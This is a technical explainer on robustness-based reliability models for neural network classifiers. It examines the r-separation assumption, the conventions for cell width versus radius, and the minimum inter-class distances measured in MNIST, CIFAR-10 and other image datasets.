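# The r-Separation Assumption and the Choice of Cell Radius in Robustness-Based Reliability Models

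## How a cell-based reliability model works

A cell-based reliability model estimates how often a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, will give a wrong answer in use. It divides the space of possible inputs into small regions called cells, estimates an error rate for each cell, and adds up the rates, weighting each by how often inputs fall in that cell. Zhao, Huang and colleagues published the first version for neural networks in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). Dong, Huang and colleagues extended it in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) and applied it to underwater and ground robots. Both groups assume that every cell has a single correct label. They justify this by r-separation, the claim that inputs with different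 correct labels lie at least 2r apart.

### Reliability and the operational profile

Software engineers define reliability as the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. The environment matters because two people who use the same program in different ways can encounter its faults at very different rates. Engineers describe a pattern of use with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the program's inputs.

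Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, carried this idea over to neural networks. They weighted every misclassified input by its probability under the operational profile and equated the total with the probability of failure on demand, a measure from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. That measure suits equipment that acts only on request, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. The cell-based model has its own name for the quantity, the probability of misclassification per input (pmi): the chance that the classifier mislabels the next input drawn from the operational profile. In symbols,

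$$\text{pmi} = \int_{X} I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx,$$

where X is the set of all possible inputs, Op(x) is the density of the operational profile at x, and I(x) equals 1 if the classifier mislabels x and 0 if it does not.

The usual estimate of pmi is the error rate on a test set. Zhao and colleagues point out that this works only if the test set matches the operational profile, and that supporting a claim of high reliability takes very many labelled samples. If the true error rate is one in 100,000, the model will usually make no errors on a test set of 10,000 images. Cells reduce the need for labels because, if one labelled image gives the correct answer for a whole neighbourhood, a computer can test thousands more points there without further human labelling.

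To bring in the cells, divide X into m regions that do not overlap and together cover everything. The integral over X is then the sum of the integrals over the cells. Write Op<sub>i</sub> for the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λ<sub>i</sub> for the share of inputs in that cell, weighted by the profile, that the classifier gets wrong. Then

$$\text{pmi} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i .$$

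Suppose three cells have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and error rates 0.001, 0.02 and 0.5. The pmi is 0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.005, or 0.0077. For a second user of the same classifier, whose inputs fall in these cells with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the pmi is 0.1065.

The sum is exact for any partition. Cell size matters only for estimating λ<sub>i</sub>, because the estimate requires deciding the correct answer at unlabelled points.

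### Distance, robustness and the correct label

The model measures closeness by L-infinity distance, the largest difference between two images in any single pixel value, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. For example, the three-pixel images (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) and (0.25, 0.40, 0.90) differ by 0.05, 0.10 and 0, so the distance between them is 0.10. The image (0.30, 0.60, 1.00) is also at distance 0.10 from the first, even though all three pixels have changed, because the distance depends only on the largest difference and not on how many pixels differ.

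A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a given distance of a centre point. In L-infinity distance, the ball is a box. A ball of radius 0.10 around the first image holds every image whose first pixel is between 0.10 and 0.30, second between 0.40 and 0.60, and third between 0.80 and 1.00. Each side is 0.20 long, twice the radius. A square grid cell therefore has the same shape as a norm ball, and Dong and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. The choice of distance is a convention that the analyst has to state. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes norm and radius as "part of the robustness specification".

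Norm balls come from research on robustness, the property that a classifier's output stays the same under small changes to its input. Neural networks often lack this property. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that changes the classifier's output, and much of the research searches for one such input inside a ball. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, contrasts that search with a statistical measure, the proportion of inputs in the ball that the classifier gets wrong. The search suits security work, where an attacker will exploit any weak point. Estimating reliability requires the proportion, because inputs in ordinary use are not chosen to cause failure and most applications can tolerate a small failure rate.

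A robust classifier can still be wrong. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input, which is perfectly robust but useless. The reliability model therefore uses robustness to the correct label, which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call astuteness in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They define a classifier as astute at a point only if it gives the correct label everywhere in the surrounding ball. The reliability model replaces this all-or-nothing test with a cell's unastuteness, the proportion of inputs in the cell that the classifier mislabels. A classifier that mislabels 3 of every 1,000 inputs in a cell would fail the original test there, but its unastuteness is only 0.003. This proportion is the λ<sub>i</sub> in the weighted sum, and computing it requires knowing the cell's correct label.

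### The four steps on a two-dimensional example

Both versions of the model use a running example from a student competition that Siemens Mobility, a maker of rail technology, held in 2021. An assessor picks a region of the unit square and a probability distribution over the square, then draws points from that distribution, colouring them red inside the region and green outside it. Contestants see only the coloured points, and must train a classifier and justify an upper bound on the probability that it mislabels the next point. Labelling a red point green is the dangerous error, as with a traffic light. Siemens stipulated that the classes do not overlap, which is a weaker condition than r-separation because two regions can share a border without overlapping.

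The model then goes through four steps.

1. **Partition.** Dong and colleagues cut the square into 250 by 250 cells, each 0.004 wide. They picked this width because it is just under 0.004013, the value they had calculated from the smallest distance between points of different colours. They call 0.004 the cell "radius", although it is the full side length of the cell. Half of it, 0.002, corresponds to the radius of a norm ball.

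2. **Estimate cell probabilities.** Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump over each data point and averages the bumps into a density. The probability of a cell is roughly the density at its centre times its area, 0.000016. This step needs no labels, but it does need data that represent future use, and developers often collect training data in equal numbers per class instead. The bumps here have a bandwidth of 0.2, fifty times the cell width, so neighbouring cells receive almost the same probability.

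3. **Estimate cell error rates.** A cell that contains data points takes their label. If it contains points with different labels, it is a cross-boundary cell, and the model assigns it the worst possible error rate, 1. An empty cell gets its label by a vote: the classifier labels random points in the cell, and the majority answer counts as correct. Once the label is settled, the analyst draws random points uniformly from the cell and records the share that the classifier gets wrong.

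4. **Assemble.** The estimates go into the weighted sum. Their variances combine into a variance for pmi, and an upper confidence bound follows as the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

The vote in the third step is the weakest of these methods. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the vote takes that answer as the correct label, and the cell's measured error is zero. Zhao and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong if such regions exist, and suggest using human labelling to find them.

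For the running example, Dong and colleagues report a pmi of 0.0049. The plain average of the cell error rates is lower, at 0.0030, because errors cluster along the border between the colours, and the border runs through a region where the operational profile puts high probability. With a uniform profile, the two figures would be equal. The error on the test set was 0.0180, more than three times the reported pmi. If the test points come from the operational profile, the test error is an unbiased estimate of pmi. Chance may explain some of the gap if the test set was small. The voting rule may also explain some of it, because it can miss errors in cells near the border, where errors are common.

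There are also reasons to be cautious about the reported 97.5% confidence bound of 0.004899, which is barely above the mean. It fits the stated formula only if the published "variance" of 0.000004 is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound would be near 0.0088. The formula also assumes that all the cell estimates are independent, which Zhao and colleagues admit is hard to justify and assume for mathematical convenience. Neighbouring cells draw their probabilities from the same overlapping bumps, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives.

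### From grid cells to norm balls for images

A grid cannot cover the space of images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The model therefore takes a different form for MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) than for points in a square.

Dong and colleagues first train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image to a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. They use 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimate the operational profile in this compressed space, where the data are less sparse. Each compressed data point then goes back to pixel space as a clean image, and a norm ball around that image takes the place of a grid cell. The result is one ball per data point, each with a weight w<sub>i</sub> from the estimated profile. Testing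 all the balls would cost too much, so the analyst draws k of them at random, measures the error rate λ<sub>i</sub> in each, and computes

$$\text{pmi} \approx \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}.$$

The identity that was exact for the grid no longer holds exactly, because balls around data points can overlap and they leave most of pixel space uncovered. The calculation depends on the assumption that future inputs will resemble the images already collected. If the data points already follow the operational profile, as the second step assumes, common kinds of image also turn up more often in a uniform random draw, and weighting by w<sub>i</sub> then counts them more heavily again. The estimate would then lean towards the most typical images, which may well be the easiest.

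Zhao and colleagues had earlier tried a different shortcut by partitioning the compressed space itself, ranking its cells by probability, and testing norm balls only for the most probable cells (170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10).

| Dataset | Test error | Plain average of cell error rates | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 |

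For both datasets the estimated pmi is higher than the test error, the reverse of the two-dimensional case. These classifiers were trained without any defence against small perturbations, and they often fail near images in general. For MNIST the weighting reduces the estimated pmi by about two thirds, which means a few very common kinds of image dominate the estimated profile. For CIFAR-10 the profile is flatter and the weighting has little effect.

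Zhao and colleagues describe the procedure as enlarging the test set around "seeds", the original data points. Each new test case inherits the label of its seed. The single-label assumption therefore matters even more for images than it did for the grid, because a wrong inherited label causes a correct answer to be recorded as an error, or an error as a correct answer.

Recent work on language models still uses a weighted sum over cells but no longer defines the cells geometrically. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, replace pixel cells with kinds of task, such as coding in Python and coding in C++, and weight each by how often users ask for it. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the same partition to teams of language-model agents. For driving software, *The Impact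 of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats each use of a classifier as one draw from a stable operational profile, and needs no cells. Two Python tasks can have different correct answers and still belong to one category, because an assessor scores each task separately. Only a model that applies one input's label to its neighbours needs to specify the distance over which that label holds.

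In 2021, the guidance on cell size was a single line in workshop slides by Xingyu Zhao, first author on the original model, titled *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES* (Zhao, 2021): keep the cell size below the r-separation distance. To follow that rule, an analyst has to know what the distance is, whether it limits the width of a cell or its radius, and whether a value measured on one collection of images will hold for the next image. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) states that a small distance between two inputs does not by itself establish that they call for the same answer.

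## What r-separation means

r-separation is a property of the inputs a classifier will meet, and it does not depend on which classifier someone trains. Yang and colleagues define it by comparing classes. Take every image that can occur with the label "cat", every image that can occur with the label "dog", and so on. The data are r-separated if

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x') \ge 2r \quad \text{whenever } x \text{ and } x' \text{ have different correct labels.}$$

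The largest valid r is half the minimum inter-class distance, D, which is the distance between the closest pair of images with different labels. For the CIFAR-10 training images, D is 0.212, so they are r-separated for every r up to 0.106.

The value of r depends on how distance is measured. Changing one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values by 0.2 produces a distance of 0.2 in both L-infinity and Euclidean distance, but changing all of them by 0.2 produces a distance of 0.2 in L-infinity and about 11 in Euclidean.

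### The dispute over accuracy and robustness

Training a classifier to withstand small perturbations usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Several research groups had suggested that this loss was unavoidable, and Tsipras and colleagues supported the idea in 2019 with an artificial example. In their data, one strong feature matches the class label but is occasionally wrong. Every other feature is a weak clue, a noisy number centred on r for one class and on −r for the other. A classifier can become highly accurate by pooling many weak clues to correct the strong feature's errors. But an attacker who may change each feature by 2r can shift all the weak clues from one class's centre to the other's. A classifier that ignores the weak clues withstands this attack but keeps the strong feature's errors.

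Yang and colleagues replied that image data do not look like this. The class centres in the example are 2r apart, but the Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so inputs from the two classes can lie arbitrarily close together. The conflict also appears only when the attacker can change an input by at least 2r, enough to turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. Robustness experiments use much smaller changes. For CIFAR-10, the conventional attack radius (the most an attacker may change any pixel value) is 0.031, about a seventh of the measured minimum distance.

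### Why a robust classifier must exist

Yang and colleagues then proved that r-separated data always admit a classifier that is correct at every data point and everywhere within r of it. The proof constructs one. For any point x and any class i, compute the score

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } i)}{r},$$

where the numerator is the distance from x to the nearest input that can occur in class i. The classifier picks the class with the lowest score. The proof that it works has three steps.

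1. **The gap.** Start at an input x that belongs to class y. Its distance to its own class is zero, so its score for y is 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so every other score is at least 2.

2. **The Lipschitz step.** Move from x to a point x′ no more than r away. By the triangle inequality, the distance to any class changes by no more than the distance moved, so each score changes by at most 1. Mathematicians call a function Lipschitz when its output can change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Here the multiple is 1/r.

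3. **The comparison.** At x′ the score for the correct class is at most 1, and every other score is at least 1. The correct class still has the lowest score.

Suppose r = 0.106 and someone alters a cat image by 0.08. The altered image is at most 0.08 from the cats and at least 0.132 from the dogs. Its cat score is at most about 0.75 and its dog score is at least about 1.25, so the classifier outputs "cat".

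The third step allows a tie. If a cat and a dog are exactly 2r apart, the point halfway between them scores 1 for both classes, but a classifier can give it only one label. The guarantee therefore requires r to be strictly less than D/2. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) defines the separation constant as half the minimum distance and considers only radii smaller than that.

### From existence to a trained network

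The constructed classifier requires the full set of images that can occur in each class. A developer has only a finite sample, and the nearest equivalent is to give each new image the label of the closest collected image. A new photograph of a cat may be closer to a collected image of a dog than to any collected image of a cat. r-separation does not rule this out, because it sets a minimum distance between classes but does not limit how spread out each class is.

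Yang and colleagues tested whether ordinary neural networks could represent a robust classifier. They trained networks with access to the test images, which is normally not allowed. On CIFAR-10, the network labelled all the test images correctly and kept the correct label on 99.99% of them under attack at radius 0.031. Without access to the test images, the same training method reached 83.87% accuracy, and 41.75% under attack. The architecture could evidently fit those images robustly, and the difficulty was in extending robustness to images the network had not seen.

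*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 models at the same attack radius and finds accuracies of 82–94% on unaltered images and 27–64% under attack. Robust training still lowers accuracy relative to an ordinary model of the same architecture, but some robust models match an ordinary model's accuracy when the benchmark measures perturbations by Euclidean distance.

Theorists have since assumed separation and asked what else robust classification requires, including how large a neural network must be. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) accept that separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but prove that a network may need to be exponentially large in the number of input dimensions to approximate it. They place points in a regular grid on a flat surface, then move each one slightly above or below the surface and label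 it by its side. A flat boundary classifies every point correctly, but a robust classifier must apply each point's label to the whole ball around it, including the part that crosses the surface. Its boundary therefore has to bend separately around every grid point, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension.

That is a worst case, and real images have more structure. If images vary in only k independent ways, the required size depends exponentially on k instead of on the number of pixels, up to a logarithmic factor. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of k of about 10 for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels each.

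The required network size also depends on how much of the available gap the classifier must cover. Kim and colleagues express this as the required radius divided by half of D. For CIFAR-10, the attack radius gives a ratio of 0.29, whereas the cell radius of 0.100 that Dong and colleagues use gives 0.94. In L-infinity distance, once the ratio exceeds one half, there are datasets for which the network's first layer must be at least as wide as the number of input dimensions or the number of data points minus one, whichever is smaller. A classifier with no errors anywhere in cells of radius 0.100 would therefore meet a far stricter standard than the usual robustness benchmark. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (2025) shows that for smaller radii, a width that grows with the logarithm of the number of data points is enough. It also assumes separation, because the distance between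 differently labelled points limits the radius.

Robustness can also require more training data. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) studies two classes separated by a flat boundary at least r from every point. With n training examples, a standard method has an expected error on unaltered inputs proportional to 1/n. But for any method, some distributions of this kind give an expected robust error of at least a constant times d/n, where d is the number of input dimensions. The extra factor of d disappears if the boundary can keep a further margin beyond r.

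In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2023) analyse a small network trained on perturbed versions of artificial, structured data, assuming that the classes are more than twice the attack radius apart. They prove that the network learns the correct label throughout the balls around its training points but does not become robust around new points. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where their adversarially trained network kept the correct label under attack on about 93% of training images but only 44% of test images. An analyst who tests such a network in cells around its training images could badly underestimate its error rate on new images.

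The theorem shows that, for separated data, a classifier can in principle have zero error in every ball if the balls are small enough. This is of limited use in a reliability model because it gives no reason to expect that a particular network will have a low error rate.

### Three limits on size

The factor of two in the definition makes it easy to confuse three limits. Each follows from D, but they apply to different things.

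A ball should exclude examples of other classes. Under r-separation, the nearest dog image is at least 2r from any cat image, so a ball centred on a cat image contains no dog images if its radius is below 2r.

Balls of different classes should not overlap. If a ball centred on a cat image and a ball of equal radius centred on a dog image share a point, the two images are at most twice the radius apart. The balls therefore cannot overlap if their radius is below D/2, which is r.

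A grid cell should not hold two classes. Two points in the same cell differ by at most the cell width in any pixel value, so a cell cannot contain both a cat and a dog if its width is below D, or equivalently if its radius is below r. This limit is half the one for keeping other examples out of a ball centred on an example. A grid cell need not have an example at its centre, so a cat and a dog could sit at opposite edges.

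For D = 0.212, the limits are:

```
        a                  D/2                        D
0       0.031              0.106                      0.212
|-------|------------------|--------------------------|----->

Ball radius: balls of different classes do not overlap
|==========================)

Ball radius: no example of another class inside the ball
|=====================================================)

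Cell width: no two classes in one grid cell
|=====================================================)
```

If the dog image nearest to a cat image is 0.212 away, a ball of radius 0.15 around the cat image contains no dog images, but it overlaps the ball of the same radius around the dog image. The point halfway between the two images lies in both balls, so it inherits the label "cat" from one and "dog" from the other. The analyst will record an error in at least one ball whatever the classifier answers there. The inherited labels are consistent only if the radius is below 0.106, half the distance between the images.

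In the image version of the model, Dong and colleagues centre each ball on an autoencoder's reconstruction of an image rather than on the original. A ball of radius below D/2 still cannot contain two classes, wherever its centre lies. But if the reconstruction changes even one pixel value by more than the radius, the original falls outside the ball, and its label is not guaranteed to apply inside it.

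### Conflicting uses of r and radius

The published reliability tables use two conventions for r. For all the two-dimensional datasets, as in the running example, Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues list D as r and the full cell width as the "radius". For images, Dong and colleagues use r for half the minimum distance, as in the original definition. Their MNIST value of 0.369 is half of 0.737, the minimum distance Yang and colleagues measured. The radius listed for images is the radius of a norm ball, so the ball's full width is twice that value.

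| Dataset | Printed r | Printed radius | Minimum distance D | Actual width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional running example | 0.004013 | 0.004 | 0.004013 | 0.004 |
| Sparse synthetic points | 0.004392 | 0.004 | 0.004392 | 0.004 |
| Dense synthetic points | 0.002001 | 0.002 | 0.002001 | 0.002 |
| MNIST | 0.369 | 0.300 | 0.737 | 0.600 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.212 | 0.200 |

In every row the width is below D, so all five choices satisfy the same rule. Errors can arise when the convention from one part of the table is applied to the other. An analyst who took r to be the full minimum distance for CIFAR-10, then chose a norm-ball radius just below it, would get balls about 0.4 wide, and balls of different classes could overlap. Treating 0.106 as a limit on width would instead make the cells half as wide as they need to be. Stating the rule as "width below D" avoids both errors.

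For images, Zhao and colleagues measure r in the autoencoder's compressed space rather than as a difference in pixel values. Their r-values of 0.1003 for MNIST and 0.1947 for CIFAR-10 therefore cannot be compared with those in the table above.

The same factor of two affects the claim in both reliability papers that r is normally 3 to 7 times the radius used in robustness studies. Yang and colleagues' figures for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, give that ratio when the full minimum distance is divided by the attack radius. Since r is half that distance, it is only about 1.5 to 3.7 times the attack radius. It is still larger than the attack radius, but by less than the papers state.

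### Labels between the data points

r-separation describes inputs that occur. The reliability model needs something more, because it draws random points from a cell and scores the classifier's answer at each one. Dong and colleagues call the extra property an "r-stable ground truth", meaning that the correct label stays the same throughout the cell. They present it as a corollary of r-separation, and argue that it should exist in any real classification task whose inputs have physical meaning.

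r-separation does not guarantee that people would give every point in a ball the same label. Suppose a classifier sorts single grey pixels into "dark" and "light", and the only pixels that occur have values from 0 to 0.2 (dark) or from 0.6 to 0.8 (light), so D is 0.4 and r is 0.2. Suppose also that people would call the values in between "light" from 0.3 upwards. A ball of radius 0.15 around the pixel at 0.2 meets all three size limits, but it reaches up to 0.35. People would call its upper end light, and a classifier that agreed with them would get a worse score for doing so.

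r-stability implies r-separation, but not the reverse. If the correct label is constant within r of every input that occurs, two inputs with different labels must be more than 2r apart, because otherwise the point halfway between them would need both labels. r-stability is therefore the stronger assumption, and evidence for r-separation supports only part of it.

The gap matters most for images, because random points in a norm ball are mostly images with independent noise in every pixel, which a camera is unlikely to produce. Dong and colleagues remark that only a small share of small cells correspond to physically plausible images. A minimum distance measured between real photographs does not directly show the correct labels of the implausible images.

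The two-dimensional example has a different problem. Every point in the square has a correct colour, and the model estimates the operational profile with Gaussian bumps, which give every point some probability. Under that profile, red and green inputs can occur arbitrarily close to the border between them, so r-separation fails for every r above zero. Yang and colleagues set aside the example of Tsipras and colleagues for the same reason. The value 0.004013 describes only the sampled points, and some cells along the border must contain both colours unless the border runs along the grid lines.

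To determine whether image labels are stable, people have to look at the altered images and say what they show. Measuring more distances cannot answer this question.

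## Distances measured in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other image datasets

The values of r that the reliability model uses for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from minimum inter-class distances that Yang and colleagues measured in 2020. They also measured these distances in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, including cats and dogs. Other researchers have since repeated some of the measurements and added new datasets, and their results suggest that r-separation is less general than it appeared from the first four datasets.

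### The measurement procedure

Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the closest training image with a different label. If a cat's nearest dog is 0.35 away and its nearest frog is 0.30 away, the distance is at most 0.30. The smallest of these distances across the training set is the train-train minimum. The test-train minimum is the smallest distance from any test image to a training image with a different label.

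| Dataset | Training images | Test images | Train-train minimum | Test-train minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 10,000 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 73,257 | 26,032 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 257,748 | 10,150 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The search was exact. An approximate search runs faster, but it can miss the closest pair and so overstate the minimum.

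These image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so every distance is a multiple of 1/255. The CIFAR-10 minimum of 0.212 is 54 brightness levels, and the SVHN minimum is 24. Each minimum depends only on the closest pair of images with different labels. In the CIFAR-10 training set, that pair differs by no more than 54 levels at any pixel value.

In all four datasets, the minimum test-train distance is larger than the minimum train-train distance. The test-train search usually covers fewer pairs, so this difference does not show that test images are easier to separate. In CIFAR-10, there are 1.125 billion pairs of training images with different labels, compared with 450 million such pairs of one test image and one training image. Neither search compares test images with each other.

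### Images removed before measuring

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few problematic images. One SVHN training image appears twice, once labelled "one" and once labelled "five". The next closest pair are similar images, also labelled "five" and "one", and Yang and colleagues judged the "one" to be clearly mislabelled. They removed three SVHN images in all, which raised the minimum to 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, they excluded three photographs that each appear twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, and two other training images that they describe as highly noisy.

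With the duplicates left in, the minimum distance in both datasets is zero, and the data are not r-separated for any r above zero.

Removing a mislabelled image is reasonable, because r-separation concerns correct labels and a five labelled "one" is a mistake in the dataset. Removing the cat and dog duplicates is harder to justify. If a photograph shows only a cat, one of its labels is wrong. If it shows both animals, either label is defensible, and the image has no single correct label. An assessor who deletes a photograph of both animals removes an example of an input that the classifier may receive in use.

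Removing the closest pair of images from different classes can only raise the minimum distance or leave it unchanged. Because "highly noisy" is a judgement with no stated threshold, it is unclear when to stop removing images. Some researchers go further and deliberately prune training examples until the classes are separated. A reported minimum should therefore come with a list of the images removed.

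Conflicting duplicates turn up in other datasets too. *OCCAM* (2024), which describes a way to save money by sending easy images to cheap classifiers, also assumes separated classes. Its check for identical images with different labels found none in CIFAR-10, 3 among 20,000 images from CIFAR-100, 4 among 40,000 from Tiny ImageNet and 8 among 40,000 from ImageNet-1K. The paper concludes that standard datasets are "quite clean", which is fair for training a classifier. But the ImageNet-1K rate is one image in 5,000, and someone who wants to show an error rate of one in 100,000 cannot ignore inputs that are 20 times as common as the errors. The count is also probably too low, since it includes only exact copies within the sample.

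### The "3 to 7 times" figure

The ratio of 3 to 7 that Zhao and colleagues give for r is actually the ratio for the full minimum distance, D. The table shows the ratios for both r and D for each dataset.

| Dataset | Attack radius (a) | D divided by a | r divided by a |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 36 | 18 |

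Restricted ImageNet falls outside the range under either reading. Its images are closer together than CIFAR-10's, and its ratio is high only because experimenters attack it with very small perturbations.

In all four datasets r exceeds the attack radius, as the existence proof requires, and SVHN has the smallest margin.

The ratios also depend on the attack radius, which is chosen by convention and has little to do with the data. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, reviewed 22 recent papers and found that 12 reported results for a single attack radius. They knew of no stated reasons for the usual choices, which are 0.1 or 0.3 for MNIST and 2, 4 or 8 brightness levels for CIFAR-10. The r for MNIST is only 1.2 times an attack radius of 0.3, while the r for CIFAR-10 is 13.5 times an attack radius of 2 brightness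 levels. The range "3 to 7 times" therefore can't be used to estimate the separation of a dataset that nobody has measured.

### Repeat measurements

Later work supports the CIFAR-10 figure. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) pooled the training and test sets, which added the pairs of test images that the earlier searches left out. They also found a minimum of 54 brightness levels (0.211765). In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) report the same minima as Yang and colleagues for MNIST and, apart from rounding, for CIFAR-10.

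For the two-dimensional running example, however, Zhao and colleagues give a minimum distance of 0.004013, while Siedel and colleagues give 0.008026 and list 0.004013 as half the minimum. Both can be right only if Zhao and colleagues halved the distance without saying so. If so, D is 0.008026, the two-dimensional example uses the same definition of r as the image datasets, and its cells are about half as wide as they could be. The other two synthetic datasets may have the same problem. With either value, the cells are narrower than D, so the rule on width still holds. Recomputing the distance from the 4,674 data points would settle the question.

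The results for Restricted ImageNet disagree. Park and colleagues report distances of 0.235 between training images and 0.271 between test and training images, compared with 0.180 and 0.224 in the earlier measurement. A difference in image size could explain this, because shrinking a photograph averages neighbouring pixels and softens sharp contrasts. A difference in which images were removed could also explain it.

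### Other datasets

The table gives the smallest L-infinity distance reported for each of five further datasets. Risse and colleagues removed duplicates and corrupted images before measuring.

| Dataset | Content | Measured by | Minimum distance D | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | Photographs, 10 classes | Park and colleagues | 0.345 | 0.173 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small grey images of clothing, 10 classes | Risse and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.18 |
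| Tiny ImageNet | Photographs, 200 classes | Risse and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.135 |
| German traffic signs | Photographs, 43 classes | Risse and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs, 100 classes | Park and colleagues | 0.067 | 0.034 |

Of these datasets, the traffic signs are the closest to a safety application, and they have almost the smallest separation. Their r of 0.035 is barely above the attack radius of 0.031 that researchers use for CIFAR-10, and about a third of the cell radius of 0.100 that the reliability model uses for CIFAR-10. Using that cell radius for the traffic signs would produce balls that overlap between classes. Many of the photographs are dark, which may explain the low separation, because pixels that are dark in both images can't differ by much.

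The CIFAR-100 figure is probably too high for the dataset as published. Park and colleagues give 0.067 in L-infinity distance but exactly 0 in the other three distances they measured. Identical images are at distance zero under every metric, so the four figures cannot all describe the same data. *OCCAM* also reports conflicting duplicates in CIFAR-100, so the 0.067 probably comes from a cleaned version.

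The smallest distance between images of different classes is usually between two training images, but in STL-10 it is between a test image and a training image (0.345, compared with 0.369 for two training images). STL-10 has 8,000 test images and only 5,000 training images, so the test-train search covers more pairs than the train-train search. The number of pairs may also explain why Risse and colleagues, who used 10,000 images from each dataset, found larger minima for MNIST (0.88) and CIFAR-10 (0.27) than Yang and colleagues did.

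On the CIFAR-10 data of Risse and colleagues, any classifier must start to trade accuracy against robustness at a perturbation size of about 0.135, which is half the minimum distance. They overlook the factor of two and interpret the distance itself as this threshold, which they put at about 0.25.

### How unusual the closest pair is

Most images are much further from other classes than the minimum distance. In CIFAR-10, the average training image is 0.479 from its nearest differently labelled neighbour, more than twice the minimum. Park and colleagues' figures indicate that the distance between the closest members of two CIFAR-10 classes ranges from 0.211 to 0.412 depending on the pair, and averages 0.309. A single cell width for the whole dataset has to suit the closest pair of classes.

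To test whether r marks a general limit on the noise classifiers can handle, Siedel and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 test images. They found no abrupt drop in accuracy at r for either of two networks. The accuracy of an ordinarily trained network fell from 91.7% on clean images to 84.1% with noise of up to 0.05, 59.3% at r and 37.5% at 0.15. A network trained on noisy images was still 88.3% accurate at r and 77.3% at 0.15. In discussing their two-dimensional data, where training with noise well above r gave the best accuracy, the researchers suggest a reason: most points are much further from the other class than the minimum distance.

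### How much of the distance comes from the classes

A large L-infinity distance between cat and dog images might mean that cats look different from dogs, or only that any two photographs differ strongly at some pixel. The second explanation is plausible because L-infinity distance is the largest of the 3,072 differences between two CIFAR-10 images. For example, if a black mast in front of a white sky moves sideways by its own width, some pixels change from black to white. The distance between the two pictures is then nearly 1, although they show the same ship. A picture of a grey ship in fog and one of a grey aeroplane in cloud could be much closer together.

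Yang and colleagues ran a control that helps distinguish the two explanations. They assigned labels to the images at random and measured the distances again. Random labels are unrelated to what an image shows, so any separation that remains must come from something other than class.

| Dataset | Train-train minimum: original / random labels | Train-train mean: original / random labels | Test-train minimum: original / random labels |
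|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 / 0.231 | 0.990 / 0.902 | 0.812 / 0.290 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 / 0.125 | 0.479 / 0.476 | 0.220 / 0.098 |
| SVHN | 0.094 / 0.012 | 0.264 / 0.259 | 0.110 / 0.102 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 / 0.000 | 0.492 / 0.485 | 0.224 / 0.000 |

The minimum distances fall in every dataset, and Yang and colleagues conclude that separation is much larger between classes than within them. This is true of the very closest pairs. In CIFAR-10, every pair of training images closer than 0.212 shares a label, although only about one in ten of all training pairs does.

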